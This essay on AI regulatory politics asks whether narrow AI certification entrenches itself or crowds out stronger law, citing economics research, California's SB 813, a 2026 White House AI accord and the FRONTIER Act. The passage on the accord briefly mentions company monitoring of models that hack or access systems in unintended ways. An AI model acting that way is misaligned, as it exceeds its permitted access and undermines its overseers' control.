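The argument also applies to good policies. Suppose an international lender makes a government drop a wasteful policy for a few years as a condition of a loan. Firms leave the business it favoured, and when the condition lapses, they no longer care enough to bring the policy back. A strong AI law might last for similar reasons once developers had built their businesses around it. In the model, therefore, whichever rule comes first has an advantage, whether it is weak or strong. But politicians who expect a scheme to outlive its purpose may refuse to introduce it at all, even when a temporary version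 would benefit everyone.

### Why a few large firms organise more easily than the public

Certified developers may defeat a strong law even if it would benefit the public more than it would cost them. Mancur Olson gave the standard explanation in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). When a campaign succeeds, everyone on the winning side benefits, including those who contributed nothing. Each person therefore has a reason to leave the work to others, and this reason is strongest in large groups where each member has little at stake.

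Suppose three certified developers would each lose $40 million a year under the strong law, and 100 million people would each gain $2. The public would gain $200 million in total, and the developers would lose $120 million. A $5 million campaign against the law would lower its chance of passing by 20 percentage points. That is worth $8 million to each developer, so any one of them would pay for the whole campaign. An equally effective campaign for the law is worth 40 cents to each member of the public, which is too little to get most people to read a leaflet about it.

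Before the certificate existed, each developer had only $10 million at stake, and the campaign was worth $2 million to each, so none would have paid the $5 million cost alone. They could have shared the cost, but each would have preferred the other two to pay. The certificate therefore raises the amount that developers would spend and removes the need for them to cooperate.

Free riding can be a serious obstacle for firms too. In an appendix, Coate and Morris extend their model to several firms that each decide separately how much to contribute. The firms sometimes fail to raise enough money to keep the policy, even though they would all be better off if they did. Three hundred developers who each benefit a little from a scheme will probably defend it less strongly than three who each benefit a great deal.

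Olson's argument about how easily firms organise applies whether they support a rule or oppose it. If the strong law would raise each of the three developers' profits to $140 million, they could organise for it as easily as against it.

### Who blocked reform after communism

The most detailed evidence that early winners defend a half-finished reform comes from the former communist countries in the 1990s, whose governments were replacing planned economies with markets. Many economists expected the losers to resist, because they thought reform would bring unemployment and falling incomes before growth, a pattern called the J-curve. The usual advice was to protect reforming governments from angry voters until enough people had benefited.

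Hellman (1998) argued in *Winners Take All* that the main obstacle to further reform was the people who had gained from the first reforms. Governments rarely reformed everything at once, and well-placed people profited from the gaps. When a government opened up foreign trade but kept domestic energy prices low, managers of state companies could buy oil and gas at subsidised prices and sell them abroad at world prices. When it freed prices without letting in new competitors, existing producers could charge monopoly prices. Some managers took cheap state credit meant to keep factories running and lent it out at high interest.

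Further reform would have closed these gaps, and the winners tried to stop it. Commercial bankers opposed measures to stabilise the economy because they were making large profits from distorted financial markets. Managers who had come to own their companies blocked rules against stripping the assets. Local officials kept competitors out of their regions, and organised crime undermined the courts. These groups wanted reform to stop halfway, as the certified developer in the first example would. They hadn't opposed reform at the start, and they didn't want the planned economy back.

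To test the J-curve, Hellman sorted the countries by a World Bank index of how far they had freed prices, opened trade and allowed private competition. He left out six countries affected by war.

| Group | Output in 1994 as a share of output in 1989 | Rise in income inequality, 1987–88 to 1993–94 |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced reformers | 83% | 18% |
| High intermediate reformers | 65% | 43% |
| Low intermediate reformers | 57% | 53% |
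| Slow reformers | 72% | 30% |

Inequality here is measured by the Gini coefficient, which is higher when income is more concentrated. The advanced reformers had the mildest slump, although they should have had the deepest if the J-curve were right. Countries that reformed halfway lost the most output and had the largest increases in inequality, as one would expect if a small group was profiting at everyone else's expense.

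The losers also had many chances to reverse reform. Voters removed reforming governments in six of the countries that had reformed most, including Poland and Hungary. Yet the World Bank's scores fell in only two countries, Bulgaria and Slovakia, and only from 0.9 to 0.8 on a scale with a maximum of 1. Leaders who were secure in office reformed less. By the end of 1995, the advanced and intermediate reformers had averaged more than three and a half changes of leader, while the slow reformers had had one at most.

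Hellman found that countries with more political rights had reformed further (a correlation of 0.78), as had countries with broader coalition governments (0.72). He took this as a sign that giving the losers a say restrained the winners.

Hellman says that these figures can't establish cause and effect. A country might have both free elections and fast reform for some third reason, such as closer ties with Western Europe. The notes to *Winners Take All* add that the income data were incomplete and that rich households had more ways to hide income. Hellman's biggest problem is that he couldn't measure the winners' political power directly, so he measured how open the system was to everyone else.

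Slantchev (2005), in *The Political Economy of Simultaneous Transitions*, dealt with some of this by comparing the two theories using yearly data from 25 former communist countries up to 1999. He accounted for war, income before the transition, trade with the European Union and foreign investment, among other factors. He measured short-term reform by inflation and long-term reform by the change in income per person since 1987.

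Slantchev's results contradict two predictions of the view that the losers from reform were the obstacle to it: that governments that answered to voters would do worse, and that high unemployment would make reform less likely to survive. For a typical country at peace, he estimated inflation of around 55% in a democracy and over 110% in an authoritarian state. Income per person was less than 24% below its 1987 level in the democracy and around 32% below in the authoritarian state. Higher unemployment went with lower inflation and better growth, although its effect on inflation in democracies was too uncertain to count as a finding.

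Two of his results partly support the J-curve theory. Leaders who stayed in office longer had lower inflation and better growth, though this effect was weak in democracies, where it would have to be strong for the theory to hold. And when unemployment was as high as 20%, his simulations showed somewhat lower inflation under authoritarian governments than under democracies.

Slantchev concludes that the evidence overwhelmingly supports Hellman, which seems too strong. His test seriously weakened the theory that losers block reform, but it couldn't observe winners blocking anything. He acknowledges that it may be impossible to measure winners' influence systematically, and that national statistics can't reveal the mechanism behind either theory. The evidence that winners obstructed reform is still mainly Hellman's account of what bankers, managers and officials did.

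That account makes premise 2 believable because it shows that people can welcome a first reform and then fight the second. But it doesn't show that a modest reward would have the same effect. Russia's early winners gained far more than any AI certificate offers. The richest fifth of Russians increased their share of national income by 20 percentage points in about six years.

Hellman was also responding to an argument much like the case for starting with certification. The economist Gérard Roland had recommended beginning with reforms that create winners, who would then defend more painful reforms later. Hellman concluded that successful reform requires both creating winners and restraining them.

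### Firms that ask for stricter rules

Some firms campaign for rules that raise their own costs. In 1983, the economist Bruce Yandle gave this kind of politics its usual name, "bootleggers and Baptists". Baptists publicly made the moral case for a law closing liquor shops on Sundays. Bootleggers wanted the same law because they could sell illegal liquor while the shops were shut.

Yandle's story is a problem for premise 2 because the bootleggers supported a stricter law. But they would have opposed a police force that also enforced the ban on illegal sales. An AI developer could similarly support a wider or tougher law but oppose giving inspectors the power to enforce it.

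Kennard (2020), in *The Enemy of My Enemy*, asks why a growing number of firms lobby for climate rules that make production more expensive. Her answer is that the rules shift market share towards firms that can adjust cheaply, which is a form of raising rivals' costs. The supplement to *The Enemy of My Enemy* works out the profit of a firm with one rival, when both choose how much to produce. In simpler notation, it is

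(*a* + *rival's cost* − 2 × *own cost*)² / 9

where *a* reflects the size of the market and the two costs are what the rule adds to each unit that the firms produce. The firm gains from a stricter rule only if the rule costs its rival more than twice as much per unit as it costs the firm itself.

Suppose *a* is 30 and profits are in millions of dollars. Without a rule, each firm earns $100 million. A rule that costs the favoured firm $1 a unit and its rival $5 raises the favoured firm's profit to $121 million. If the rule costs the rival only $1.50, the favoured firm's profit falls to about $97 million, even though it still hurts the rival more.

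A narrow certificate could push a developer over this threshold. Suppose a strong law would cost two developers $4 a unit, leaving each with a profit of about $75 million. One then gets certified and, in the process, builds most of the testing and monitoring that the law would require. The law would now cost it only $1.50 a unit, and its profit under the law would be about $107 million, more than it would earn with no rule.

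The best reply to premise 2 from those who see certification as a first step is probably that the money a developer spends on getting certified may also be useful under the stronger law, unlike the switching costs in Coate and Morris's model. Still, the $107 million the developer would earn under that law is less than the $130 million it earned under the certificate in the first example. It would support the law only if the certificate's rent was below $7 million or if the law preserved some of the reward.

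Firms can also support a rule that sounds ambitious as a way to defend a weak one. *Market responses to global governance* discusses major European companies that received free carbon permits between 2005 and 2008, in the early years of the EU's emissions trading scheme. It argues that companies with lenient rules at home can profit from an international climate agreement that helps keep those rules in place. Such a company could sincerely praise the agreement while lobbying against any tightening of its own permits.

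The political scientist Rebecca Perlman has described how agrochemical companies turn against their own older products. While a company holds the patent on a pesticide, it has every reason to insist that the product is safe. After the patent expires, other manufacturers can sell cheap copies. A stricter safety standard that forces the old pesticide off the market then hurts those manufacturers most and sends farmers to the company's newer, patented product. The company can also argue effectively for the standard because it knows a great deal about the old product's risks. Many people explain DuPont's eventual support for limits on ozone-depleting gases in a similar way.

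AI developers replace their products much faster than pesticide makers do. A developer might therefore accept a standard that its old models would fail if its next model would pass and its competitors' models would not.

### Profits, rivals and time horizon

Whether a firm opposes or supports a stronger rule depends first on how its profit under that rule would compare with its profit now. A certificate affects the firm's position most when it brings a large reward that the stronger rule would end. When the reward is small, as it appears to be in Connecticut, the firm will take nearly the same position as it would without a certificate. Lawmakers can therefore learn something about a firm's likely position from the size of the reward, even before they know anything about its politics.

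The second condition is whether the strong rule applies to the firm's rivals. A developer can't gain market share from a law that doesn't cover its main competitor. Genovese (2019) makes the related point that, in climate policy, highly polluting firms in industries with a lot of foreign trade may be less able to absorb regulation and so should be more sensitive to it. A developer with strong foreign competitors might oppose a national law but support an international agreement with the same requirements.

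The third factor is how far ahead the firm looks. In *Asset Revaluation and the Existential Politics of Climate Change*, Colgan, Green and Hale (2020) describe climate politics as a contest between owners of assets that cause climate change, such as fossil fuel plants, and owners of assets that it threatens, such as coastal property. In their theory, a firm's position depends on how the present and future value of these assets changes, so the position may change over time.

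Suppose the strong law would leave the certified developer with $90 million a year for three years, after which its weaker rivals would close and its profit would rise permanently to $140 million a year. Compared with keeping the certificate, the developer would lose $40 million a year for three years and then gain $10 million a year. If it discounts future profits at 5% a year, the losses are worth about $109 million today and the gains about $173 million, so it supports the law. At 10%, the losses are worth about $99 million and the gains only $75 million, so it opposes the law. Without a certificate, it would lose only $10 million a year for three years and then gain $40 million a year, so it would support the law at either rate.

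## Whether partial measures reduce demand for regulation

Voters, campaigners and lawmakers might stop asking for a strong AI law because a weaker measure already exists. This is premise 3, and it could hold even if no AI company lobbied. The evidence comes mainly from environmental policy, where companies often adopt voluntary programmes and governments often try cheap measures before expensive ones.

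### Voluntary programmes by companies

*Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (Malhotra, Monin and Tomz, 2018) reports experiments on three groups that press for environmental rules: voters, activists and government officials. Participants learned about voluntary environmental programmes, in which companies limit their own pollution or waste without a legal requirement. The researchers then tested whether participants still wanted much stricter government regulation, such as a ban on all plastic packaging for food and drinks.

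All three groups became less supportive of strict regulation, even though the voluntary programmes were fairly modest. The result for activists is the most surprising, since one would expect committed environmentalists to recognise the limits of such programmes. The result for officials may matter more in practice because they can act on their views directly.

The effect depended on how many companies joined. In a 2017 working paper, Malhotra and colleagues reported that they saw it only when nearly all the companies in an industry took part. In the published version, they report more cautiously that the effect was strongest when all of them did. If the earlier wording is right, a programme that covers half an industry would not reduce demand for regulation, but under the later wording it could still reduce demand a little.

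The level of participation plausibly affects demand for regulation. Suppose an industry has six equally polluting companies, and each one that joins a programme cuts its pollution by 30%. If all six join, the industry's pollution falls by 30%, and a voter might be satisfied. If only three join, it falls by 15%, and the voter might want a law, either because 15% is too little or because it seems unfair that the other three did nothing. Holdouts should worry people even more in AI, where one careless developer could cause a disaster however careful the others are.

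Olson's free-rider problem makes full participation hard to arrange, though much less so for six AI developers than for six hundred food companies.

Malhotra writes in an article for Stanford's business school (2019) that a company may do more than the law requires to persuade citizens, activists and politicians that it is solving the problem and that a burdensome rule is unnecessary. One of his examples is stock exchanges' automatic trading halts, which may head off a tax. This is still corporate influence, but it works by changing what people ask for.

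### When corporate action raises support for a law

*Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance* (Dana and Nadler, 2019) suggests instead that a company's announcement of voluntary changes can increase support for legislation, although the effect depends on a person's political orientation. The paper reports two studies on practices that some companies adopt voluntarily and some people want to make compulsory, such as sustainable forestry and cage-free eggs. News that companies are changing could make a law seem unnecessary, or it could draw attention to a problem that people hadn't thought needed a law.

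The two papers cover different kinds of law, which may explain much of the disagreement. Dana and Nadler asked about laws that would require what companies had already begun to do, while Malhotra and colleagues asked about laws that would go much further. Both results could therefore be true of the same industry. If every leading AI developer hired an outside auditor, people might become more willing to support a law requiring outside audits but less willing to support one that let an agency halt a release. A voluntary certification scheme would then make it easier to pass a law requiring the same certification and harder to pass anything stronger.

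Another possible explanation is that a few well-known companies can show that a practice is affordable while most others have obviously not adopted it. A law then looks both practical and necessary. Once the whole industry has adopted the practice, a law still looks practical but less necessary, because no companies remain that it would force to change.

Political orientation could also matter, because people who distrust regulators may listen to a company that endorses a rule. Dana and Nadler suggest that legislators could use such endorsements when explaining a bill to the public. These explanations are plausible, but the experiments differ in several ways at once, so comparing them can't show which is right.

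Companies' public positions don't always change opinion. *Policymaker Responses to CEO Activism* describes a 2019 study by Chatterji and Toffel in which opposition from Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, reduced support for Indiana's Religious Freedom Restoration Act, but a chief executive's support for action on climate change had no effect. People may have been harder to sway on climate because they had been hearing about it for decades. Few people have firm opinions about AI audits, so a prominent commitment might sway them more easily in either direction.

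Officials may also respond to a voluntary programme by asking for more. Dana and Nadler cite earlier research in which regulators demand higher compliance from companies that have advertised their environmental virtue. A developer that passes a demanding audit shows that the standard can be met, and an agency may reasonably ask why its competitors don't meet it too.

### A cheap government policy next to an expensive one

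Connecticut's certification scheme is a government programme rather than a promise that companies make among themselves. The experiments closest to it are probably those of Hagmann, Ho and Loewenstein (2019), who tested whether a cheap climate policy reduces support for an expensive one.

The cheap policy was a nudge, which steers people's choices without forbidding anything or changing prices much. Electricity companies would put customers on a renewable energy plan unless they opted out. The expensive policy was a carbon tax of $40 per ton. In the first experiment, 201 people recruited online imagined being policymakers. Half could adopt the tax or do nothing. The other half could adopt the tax, the nudge, both or neither, so nobody had to give up the tax to get the nudge. Support for the tax was 70% in the first group and 55% in the second.

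The table gives this result and several later ones. In some experiments, every participant decided on both policies, and the researchers varied only the order.

| Policy and participants | Support without the nudge, or before it | Support with the nudge, or after it |
|---|---|---|
| Carbon tax, first experiment | 70% | 55% |
| Carbon tax, repeated with about 400 people | 72% | 63% |
| Carbon tax, with its costs to households spelled out | 46% | 38% |
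| The costly version again, with new participants | 45% | 26% |
| The costly version, with a nudge about pensions instead | 44% | 44% |
| Carbon tax, with the order varied | 61% | 43% |
| Expansion of social security, with a pension nudge | 59% | 41% |
| Carbon tax, graduates of a public policy school | 76% | 59% |

The pension nudge had no effect on support for the carbon tax. This suggests that people treated the green energy nudge as a partial solution to the same problem, rather than just being reluctant to adopt two policies at once. The effect was no smaller among the policy graduates, although more than half had worked in jobs that influenced public policy.

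The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. In the second and third rows, the fall was about 8 percentage points, small enough that chance could explain it. Across all the environmental experiments, the average effect was 0.30 standard deviations, which researchers usually call small to moderate. Raimi (2022), reviewing behavioural approaches to climate change, also says that such effects are often small and are not inevitable.

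People who considered the nudge first were less likely to support the tax, but considering the tax first did not change support for the nudge. A legislature that wants both a certification scheme and a strong safety law might therefore do better to debate the law first.

Hagmann, Ho and Loewenstein also tested whether information could remove the effect. In their last experiment, 70% supported the tax when they considered it first, and 60% did when they considered the nudge first. Support was 72% in a third group, which considered the nudge first but also learned that it would do little about total emissions because most come from other sources. Learning this hardly changed support for the nudge, which was 79% compared with 82%.

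This finding is encouraging for supporters of narrow certification, because telling people plainly what a certificate covers might be enough to prevent complacency. However, participants read the correction just before they decided. In politics, a warning about a certificate's limits would have to compete with months of marketing by the certified companies.

Participants generally rated the nudge at least as effective as the tax, although the tax would cut emissions far more. The researchers think people exaggerated the nudge's effect because they wanted to avoid a painful cost. Some evidence fits this explanation, since support for the carbon tax also recovered, to 73%, when people were told that the government could use the revenue to cut other taxes. But in an earlier experiment, stressing the cost of the tax didn't make the nudge reduce support any further. Even people who knew that the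 tax was more effective became less willing to adopt it when the nudge was available.

A carbon tax raises the price of heating and petrol, whereas most voters would probably expect a strong AI law to cost AI companies money. If people settle for a nudge mainly to save themselves money, a certificate should reduce support for an AI law by less than a nudge reduces support for a carbon tax. Lawmakers might behave more like the participants in these experiments, because passing the law would take their own time and political capital.

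### Doing just enough to prevent a law

A voluntary measure can also reduce demand for regulation when everyone judges it correctly. In a model by Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000), people who want a law have to learn about the issue, organise and campaign. Companies can avoid the law by improving their conduct until its remaining benefit is no longer worth that effort.

Let *B* be the value of the law to the public, *k* the cost of a campaign for it and *p* the chance that the campaign succeeds. If companies offer a voluntary programme worth *x* to the public, then the law would add only *B* − *x*. The campaign isn't worth running if

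*p* × (*B* − *x*) ≤ *k*

so the smallest programme that prevents it is worth

*B* − *k* / *p*

Suppose the law would be worth $200 million to the public and the campaign would cost $60 million.

| Chance that the campaign succeeds | Smallest programme that prevents it |
|---|---|
| 100% | $140 million |
| 50% | $80 million |
| 30% or less | None |

When a law has little chance of passing, companies don't need to offer anything to prevent it. A generous voluntary programme may therefore suggest that companies take the threat of a law seriously. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett found some support for this in American data on toxic chemicals. Companies cut their releases more where conservation groups had more members, which the researchers used as a measure of political pressure.

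In this model, crowding out can leave everyone at least as well off. Suppose the campaign is certain to succeed and the law would cost companies $100 million. The public would gain $200 million from the law but spend $60 million on the campaign, for a net gain of $140 million. If companies instead offer a programme that is worth $140 million to the public and costs them $60 million, the public does equally well and the companies save $40 million. This is still crowding out, because the law fails as a result of the programme.

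That result depends on the public knowing what the programme is worth. If the programme looks worth $140 million but is worth $30 million, the public gives up $110 million without realising it. The nudge experiments make this worry more serious, since even policy graduates overrated the cheaper measure.

The programme also has to last, but companies may be able to weaken it once campaigners have disbanded, because restarting a campaign may cost more than continuing it would have. If the cost of a campaign rises from $60 million to $100 million, companies can let the programme's value fall from $140 million to $100 million before a new campaign is worthwhile.

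*Private Politics and Public Regulation* (Egorov and Harstad, 2017) models how a company, a group of activists and a regulator interact over time. The company can regulate itself, the activists can organise a boycott, and the regulator can impose a rule. In the model, allowing the company to regulate itself saves administrative costs but causes delay.

An agency can make a series of sensible decisions to delay a rule and still leave the public much worse off than if it had acted at the start. Suppose a rule would cost the agency $20 million to write and enforce, and a company's conduct causes $5 million of harm a month. If the agency expects the company to fix the problem within three months, it expects waiting to cause up to $15 million of harm and save $20 million, so it waits. If the company still hasn't acted after three months but seems just as likely to act soon, the agency has the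 same reason to wait again. After a year, the harm has reached $60 million, three times the cost of the rule.

In Egorov and Harstad's model, who gains from self-regulation depends on whether there is an active regulator. Without one, companies regulate themselves to avoid or end boycotts, which helps activists and hurts companies. With an active regulator, companies regulate themselves to prevent a public rule, which helps companies and hurts activists. Activists then have a reason to keep a boycott going, because the boycott makes public regulation more likely.

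Whether an AI safety campaigner supports a voluntary audit could therefore depend on whether premise 5 holds in the country concerned. The campaigner could welcome the audit where no government would have acted, and oppose the same audit where a law was about to pass.

### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, according to Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs*. Each company agreed to set up four layers of control.

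1. The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment (whether they behave as intended) during training and deployment. It pays particular attention to cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and to models that hack or access systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
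4. An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The accord resembles narrow certification in that outsiders assess only some risks at some firms. But it doesn't create a certificate or any legal protection, so it gives companies little to defend beyond their reputations. It therefore tests premise 3 better than it tests premises 1 and 2.

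No one can enforce the accord in court. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes it as a voluntary framework rather than a new law, with no common government-appointed auditor and no single testing method. The companies will meet regularly to develop standards. A company could choose a lenient auditor and still meet its commitment to have one, and a company that dropped its auditor would be breaking a promise, not a law. The four layers also don't require companies to publish what the auditor finds. Outsiders will therefore find it hard to tell how much a company's controls are worth, which the public in Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett's model needs to know.

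Participation in the accord is close to what Malhotra and colleagues found most effective at reducing demand for regulation. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said that the leaders of "every major American lab" had made the commitment, in a post quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). This is his own count, and Microsoft, Amazon and all foreign developers are missing from the signatories. American companies that stay out strengthen the case for an American law that would bind them, but the absence of Chinese companies may weaken it, because opponents can say that the law would burden only domestic developers.

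The accord could also be a first step toward binding law. Its text says "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", and Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026) reports that the White House is considering binding rules. If Dana and Nadler are right, the accord should make a law that codifies these steps more popular, since the law would only require what the leading companies have already promised. It would also place little extra burden on those companies. The accord may do much less to build support for a law that goes further, such as one that lets a public agency stop a release, and Malhotra and colleagues' results suggest it could reduce support for such a law.

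How much regulation the accord can displace depends on how likely a strong federal law was without it. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." If this administration was never going to support a strong law, the accord can't have prevented one yet. It could still reduce the demand for regulation under a later president or in the states.

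No published survey experiment appears to have tested whether AI commitments, audits or certificates change public support for AI laws. Ordinary opinion polls can't show whether they do, because even if most respondents want AI regulation, more might have wanted it if the companies had promised nothing.

The experiment would be easy to run. One group would read nothing about the accord, a second would read that three of the six companies had accepted outside audits, and a third that all six had. A fourth group would read the same text as the third and also learn that nobody can penalise a company for breaking its promise. Everyone would then say whether they supported a law requiring the same audits, and whether they supported one letting an agency halt a release. With just under 400 people per group, researchers would have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in support from 60% to 50%. They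 would need about 4,200 per group for the same chance of detecting a fall to 57%.

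## Liability shields, preemption and fixed standards

A future government could replace the White House accord without repealing anything, because the accord isn't law. Premise 4 is about schemes that are harder to remove. The legal text can itself make removal harder by protecting certified developers from lawsuits, stopping states from passing stricter rules, or fixing a technical standard that only the legislature can change.

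### How SB 813 lost its shield

Early drafts of California's SB 813, available in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), dealt with how long occupational therapists must keep client records. By March 2025, it had become an AI certification bill under which the state attorney general would approve private certifiers. A certificate would defeat any suit over injury or property damage caused by the certified product, unless the plaintiff alleged intentional misconduct.

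The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) calls this "civil immunity" and gives an example. A company buys certified self-driving software, notices serious safety problems and puts its vehicles on the road anyway, and one of them kills a pedestrian. The family could not sue the company or the software's developer. The bill's only penalty was that the certifier might lose its approval.

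The protection then shrank from draft to draft.

| Version | Who approves certifiers | Effect of certification in an injury suit |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Attorney general | Defeats the suit, for developers and for businesses using the product |
| Amendments of April 2025 | Attorney general | Court presumes that the developer took due care, but other evidence can overcome this |
| June 2026 | A new state commission | None specified |
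| Enacted September 2026 | Government Operations Agency | An audit is relevant but doesn't decide the case |

Governor Newsom signed SB 813 on September 9, but the enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), no longer contains a liability shield. AI Frontiers wrote that the bill had failed, but only the shield was dropped. The law doesn't require anyone to hire a certifier, and the agency has until January 2028 to decide how certifiers qualify. The clause about audits came from amendments described in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026). Its wording doesn't favour defendants, so an injured person could presumably use an audit too.

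The advocacy groups California Initiative for Technology & Democracy, Children's Advocacy Institute and TechEquity asked for the shield's removal in 2025. The Consumer Attorneys of California also opposed it. McNerney agreed to the weaker presumption in response to objections like these, and a later draft dropped that too.

Technology trade groups also opposed the 2025 bill, even though their members stood to gain from the shield. The California Chamber of Commerce complained about vague terms and the exclusion of industry from the certifying bodies. TechNet wanted the state to use existing international standards. No company held a certificate yet, so none had an advantage to lose. The episode suggests that a shield is fairly easy to remove before anyone has it, but it can't show how hard removal would be afterwards.

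### One injury under four legal rules

Suppose a warehouse robot running on a certified AI model crushes a worker's hand, and she sues the developer for $1 million. Her lawyers have emails from engineers warning that the model sometimes failed to recognise people in dark clothing. In an ordinary negligence suit, she would have to prove that the developer failed to take reasonable care and that this caused her injury. If she has a 60% chance of winning, the developer's expected payout is $600,000.

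The judge dismisses the case once it is clear that immunity applies, regardless of the emails. If her lawyers hadn't already obtained them, they might never have been able to.

An affirmative defence, which the defendant has to raise and prove, defeats a claim even if everything the plaintiff says is true. Under the March 2025 draft, the developer would only have had to prove that the model was certified at the time of the accident. In practice, this is very close to immunity. The exception for intentional misconduct probably wouldn't help the plaintiff, because the emails show that engineers knew of a danger, not that anyone intended to hurt her.

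With a rebuttable presumption, the court assumes that the developer took due care until the worker produces evidence to the contrary. The developer's internal emails are such evidence, so her case goes on much as before. The presumption adds less to her burden than it seems to, because she already had to prove carelessness. It would do more harm to a worker who couldn't get the developer's internal records.

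Under the fourth rule, the certificate or audit is only evidence, which the jury weighs along with the emails. If the certificate lowers the plaintiff's chance of winning from 60% to 50%, it saves the developer $100,000 on average, compared with $600,000 under immunity or the affirmative defence.

Connecticut's pilot and California's enacted law both follow this fourth rule, but they differ in a way that could matter to the worker. If the emails showed recklessness, a Connecticut developer couldn't use its certificate at all, while a California jury could still consider the audit but would be free to give it little or no weight.

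### Certainty and its price

The case for a strong shield is that developers don't know in advance what a court will consider careful. The certainty a certificate would provide might persuade a cautious company to release a useful product, or to join a scheme it could otherwise ignore. The Consumer Attorneys replied that courts can already take good standards into account. A company could tell the jury that it had met a demanding standard, but meeting a poor one shouldn't let it escape liability. That reply is persuasive, although it leaves developers with less certainty than a shield would.

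The California Senate Judiciary Committee analysis warned that a certified developer would have little financial reason to do more than the certificate required. A business using the product would have a reason not to look for problems, because knowing about them might help a victim prove intent.

A shield can also weaken other laws without repealing them. California's SB 243, which was under consideration in 2025 and has since become law, gives families a right to sue over harm from companion chatbots. The committee pointed out that if a certified chatbot encouraged a user to commit suicide, the shield would block the family's suit despite SB 243. To prevent this, the legislature would have to write an exception into every later law that relied on private suits for injuries, and certified developers could oppose each one.

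### Section 230 and its defenders

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 is the best-tested liability shield in American technology law. In 1995, a New York court had held the online service Prodigy responsible for a user's defamatory post, partly because Prodigy moderated its message boards. Congress didn't want companies to be punished for moderating, so Section 230 stops courts from treating an online service as the publisher of what its users write. It also overrides inconsistent state laws.

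Courts soon read Section 230 broadly. Kenneth Zeran sued America Online after a hoaxer posted his phone number there in advertisements for T-shirts mocking the Oklahoma City bombing. In 1997, a federal appeals court rejected his suit, holding that Section 230 protected the company even though Zeran had told it about the posts.

Google, Facebook and many smaller companies built their businesses on this protection. In August 2017, senators proposed lifting it for websites that helped sex traffickers, and the Internet Association, a trade group that represented both companies, opposed the bill. The association endorsed the bill that November, after the sponsors changed the wording. Congress passed the law in early 2018, by 388 votes to 25 in the House and 97 to 2 in the Senate. Congress had taken 22 years to narrow the protection significantly for the first time, and the change concerned a crime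 that no company wanted to be seen defending.

Broader attempts to change Section 230 were less successful. In 2020, Joe Biden called for its repeal, and Donald Trump vetoed a defence bill partly because the bill didn't repeal it. Congress overrode the veto and left Section 230 unchanged.

Section 230's history is good evidence that a liability shield can gain powerful defenders and survive widespread dissatisfaction. It is weaker evidence that profit was the reason, because civil liberties groups defended the law as a protection for free speech and its critics were divided. Many Democrats wanted platforms to remove more content, while many Republicans wanted them to remove less. Section 230's protection is also automatic and free, whereas a developer has to earn a certificate and can lose it. The comparison fits the March 2025 draft of SB 813 reasonably well, but it is of little use for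 understanding an evidence rule like Connecticut's.

### Federal preemption

Congress can decide what happens to state laws on a subject it regulates. Suppose a federal law requires one AI audit a year and a state requires two. Floor preemption would leave the state's rule in force because it is stricter, while ceiling preemption would override it.

A ceiling matters because it closes so many routes at once. Suppose ten states each have a 10% chance of passing a stronger AI law in a given year. If their decisions are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is

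1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%

Under a ceiling, all ten chances disappear and only Congress can act. The real loss would be smaller than this suggests, because states influence each other and one state's law doesn't protect the whole country. But removing the ceiling would take another act of Congress.

Proposed federal limits on state AI laws have become narrower. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. According to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026), the draft would have imposed a three-year block on state laws governing the development of AI models. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) says the block could have covered all three existing state laws on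 frontier developers.

Brad Carson, who leads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, complained in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) that the draft turned a minimum standard into a maximum. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that 203 state lawmakers from 42 states also signed a letter opposing the three-year preemption. They expected technology companies to use it in court against state laws. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, thought the draft was the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but that its preemption made it worse than nothing as written.

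### What the FRONTIER Act would require

Obernolte and Trahan introduced a successor, the FRONTIER Act, on July 23. Under the bill, a developer's duties depend on its size (U.S. House of Representatives, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). Revenue and spending on AI are totaled over the previous three years.

| Developer | Threshold | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Has trained, or begun training, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report on each new model and report serious incidents |
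| Large frontier | Also has revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI spending | Publish and follow a safety plan, with an outside audit every year |
| Very large frontier | Also has revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending | Hire a licensed IVO to assess whether its safety measures are adequate |

The act covers few firms and few harms. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that threatens more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. But it would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. A first order would last up to 45 days, and a final order 90 days, with the option of renewal. Connecticut's and California's certification laws include no such power.

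The act also shields certifiers from liability. Nobody could sue a licensed IVO over a catastrophe involving a model it had assessed, except for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct. Even then, an IVO that had followed the rules would win automatically. The reason for the shield is that a small certifier couldn't pay for a billion-dollar disaster. However, it would give certifiers a reason to oppose reforms that would take it away, and it would remove one reason for them to be careful.

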